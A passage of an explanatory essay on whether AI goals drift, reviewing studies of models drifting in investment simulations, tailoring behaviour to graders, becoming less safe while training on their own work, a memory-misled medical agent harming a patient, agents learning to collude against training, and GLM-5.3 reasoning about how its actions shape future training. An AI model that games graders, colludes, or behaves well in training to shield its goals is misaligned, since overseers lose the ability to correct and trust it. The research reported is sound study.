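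A model that drifts this way may keep holding oil stocks because it is continuing an earlier pattern, without having come to value money as an end. When the researchers replaced the money-making phase with one long, meaningless message, the models mostly drifted less, so the length of the record was not the main problem. When they replaced the models' own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the models tended to continue whatever pattern they saw in the record, though Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive.

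Newer models are better at keeping to their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models from four families the goal of making money and pressed them to focus on emissions instead. All the models except GPT-4o mini stuck to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when a newer model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly for 30 steps, it often carried on in the same way. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

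In a harder version, where the goal had changed partway through, GPT-5.1 was the only model that reliably recovered within ten steps. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money to match it, but kept the stocks that GPT-4o mini should have sold. This could matter for research, where one AI may take over a project from another and read the full record of its work.

The same tendency can also preserve a goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

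These models are now well behind the best ones. Neither study tested final goals, since the researchers gave each goal in a prompt. Drifting from such a goal is more like an employee losing track of an assignment than a person changing what she lives for.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has evidence about training from its work with OpenAI. It measured how far models changed their behaviour to suit what they believed a grader preferred. The figure was 24% for an earlier version of one model and 40% for a later one. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 33% in the ordinary version and 86% in a version researchers had trained to exploit flaws in grading.

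Engineers use reward to teach a model other things, such as how to write good code, so a model that aims for the grader's approval has started to pursue part of the teaching method. A model rewarded for surprise might likewise keep seeking useless surprises, like the program that kept changing television channels. But the figures do not show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake, and nobody has run the equivalent test on a capable model rewarded for curiosity.

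### Training on its own findings

The third way an AI's goals could change is through what it learns from its own work. A research AI would probably train on its results, or at least keep notes and reread them. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned from its own test results, but it left its language model unchanged.

Of the systems studied in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the closest to open-ended inquiry was a language model that makes up coding problems for itself, tries to solve them and trains on the results. The researchers ran this process for 200 steps and checked every ten steps how the model responded to harmful requests. Its answers became steadily less safe, though nobody had set out to make it more harmful.

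Notes alone can have a similar effect. In another test, a coding agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when it had access to its notes. The share of requests that led to working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records might mislead it. In one, a medical agent's notes suggested that patients responded well to reassurance, so it told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. In over 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had worked before, against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve.

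Like the investment studies, these tests measured behaviour, not final goals. A model that stops refusing harmful requests may have lost a habit rather than gained a goal of doing harm. The medical agent may still have had the goal of helping but followed a very bad rule for doing so.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) gives enough detail to check whether an agent gained anything by changing. Han, Xiong and colleagues trained a small language model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for using the tool. They then had it work through up to five easy problems, keeping a record of its results, before testing it on hard ones.

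In the test, the model lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for answering without it. A right answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The model could solve most easy problems without the tool, so it was right to stop using it for those. On a hard problem, the tool was worth the extra 0.5 units if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

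| On hard problems | With no easy problems first | After five easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tool | 57.3% | 17.2% |
| Got the right answer | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| Average earnings, calculated from the rows above | 2.5 units | 2.0 units |

The agent did worse on the measure it was learning from because it had drawn a sensible lesson from easy problems and applied it where it was false. If Gillis is right, minds that let themselves drift should do better science, but here drifting made an agent worse at mathematics. This is only weak evidence against him, because solving a series of easy problems doesn't put an agent through an ontological crisis.

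In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, the change could earn the agents money. Eight agents each decided whether to collude. The colluders' money grew by 20% if enough agents joined in and shrank by 20% if too few did. When success required four colluders, training the agents not to collude cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. But when two or four colluders were enough, the rate rose again as the agents saw that collusion worked. An AI that learned mainly from what succeeded might stop following its designers' rules in the same way, whatever it was investigating.

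According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), proofs that an agent would preserve its goals while modifying itself cover only certain idealized agents under particular conditions. It is an open question whether systems based on language models would preserve their goals over a long series of updates. The survey adds that if a system changes how it chooses its successors, any guarantee about the old method needs checking again.

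An AI that understood its own training might be able to resist these changes. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research noticed possible early signs of this while reading records of routine tests. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), they report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later models. For example, it considers that if it misbehaves now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more common. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tests did not mention training.

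This looks like a real system using the reasoning behind goal-content integrity. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behaving well during training so that training would not change its goals. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit grew out of attempts to earn reward during reinforcement learning. If so, the model may have reasoned about its score first and about its successors only later.

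The reasoning appeared only occasionally, and the observation does not establish that it would protect a goal. A model can hardly protect a goal from a change it does not detect, and the agents in Han and colleagues' experiments gave up their tools gradually, over a series of easy problems.

### Where a drifting goal might end up

Gillis argues that an AI capable of pioneering science could not keep a fixed goal, but he concedes that his argument leaves "huge classes of dangerous AI" untouched. In his view, a paperclip maximizer would have to drift to some other goal before it could threaten us, and that goal might be very alien.

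Gillis's argument also applies to good goals. If an AI must give up the goal of making paperclips to do pioneering science, it must also give up the goal of curing malaria. Engineers who believed Gillis would have less reason to worry about paperclips, but also less reason to trust that an AI would keep a goal they had chosen with care.

If an AI's goal drifted, it would matter where it stopped. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures the goal as moving through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis holds in a strong form, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If there is an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers and obeys, the goal could settle in only one place. There might also be a handful of such places, in which case engineers would need to start the AI somewhere that leads to a good one. Or the goal might never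 settle at all.

Gillis suspects that there are such places and offers one candidate, the goal of keeping as many options open as possible. He has a "small small small hope" that an AI with this goal would want to talk to us or absorb our ideas before using our bodies for parts. Tegmark included a version of this goal, called causal entropy, in a list of things an AI could maximize without any risk of the goal becoming undefined, but he saw no reason to think that maximizing any of them would keep humanity alive.
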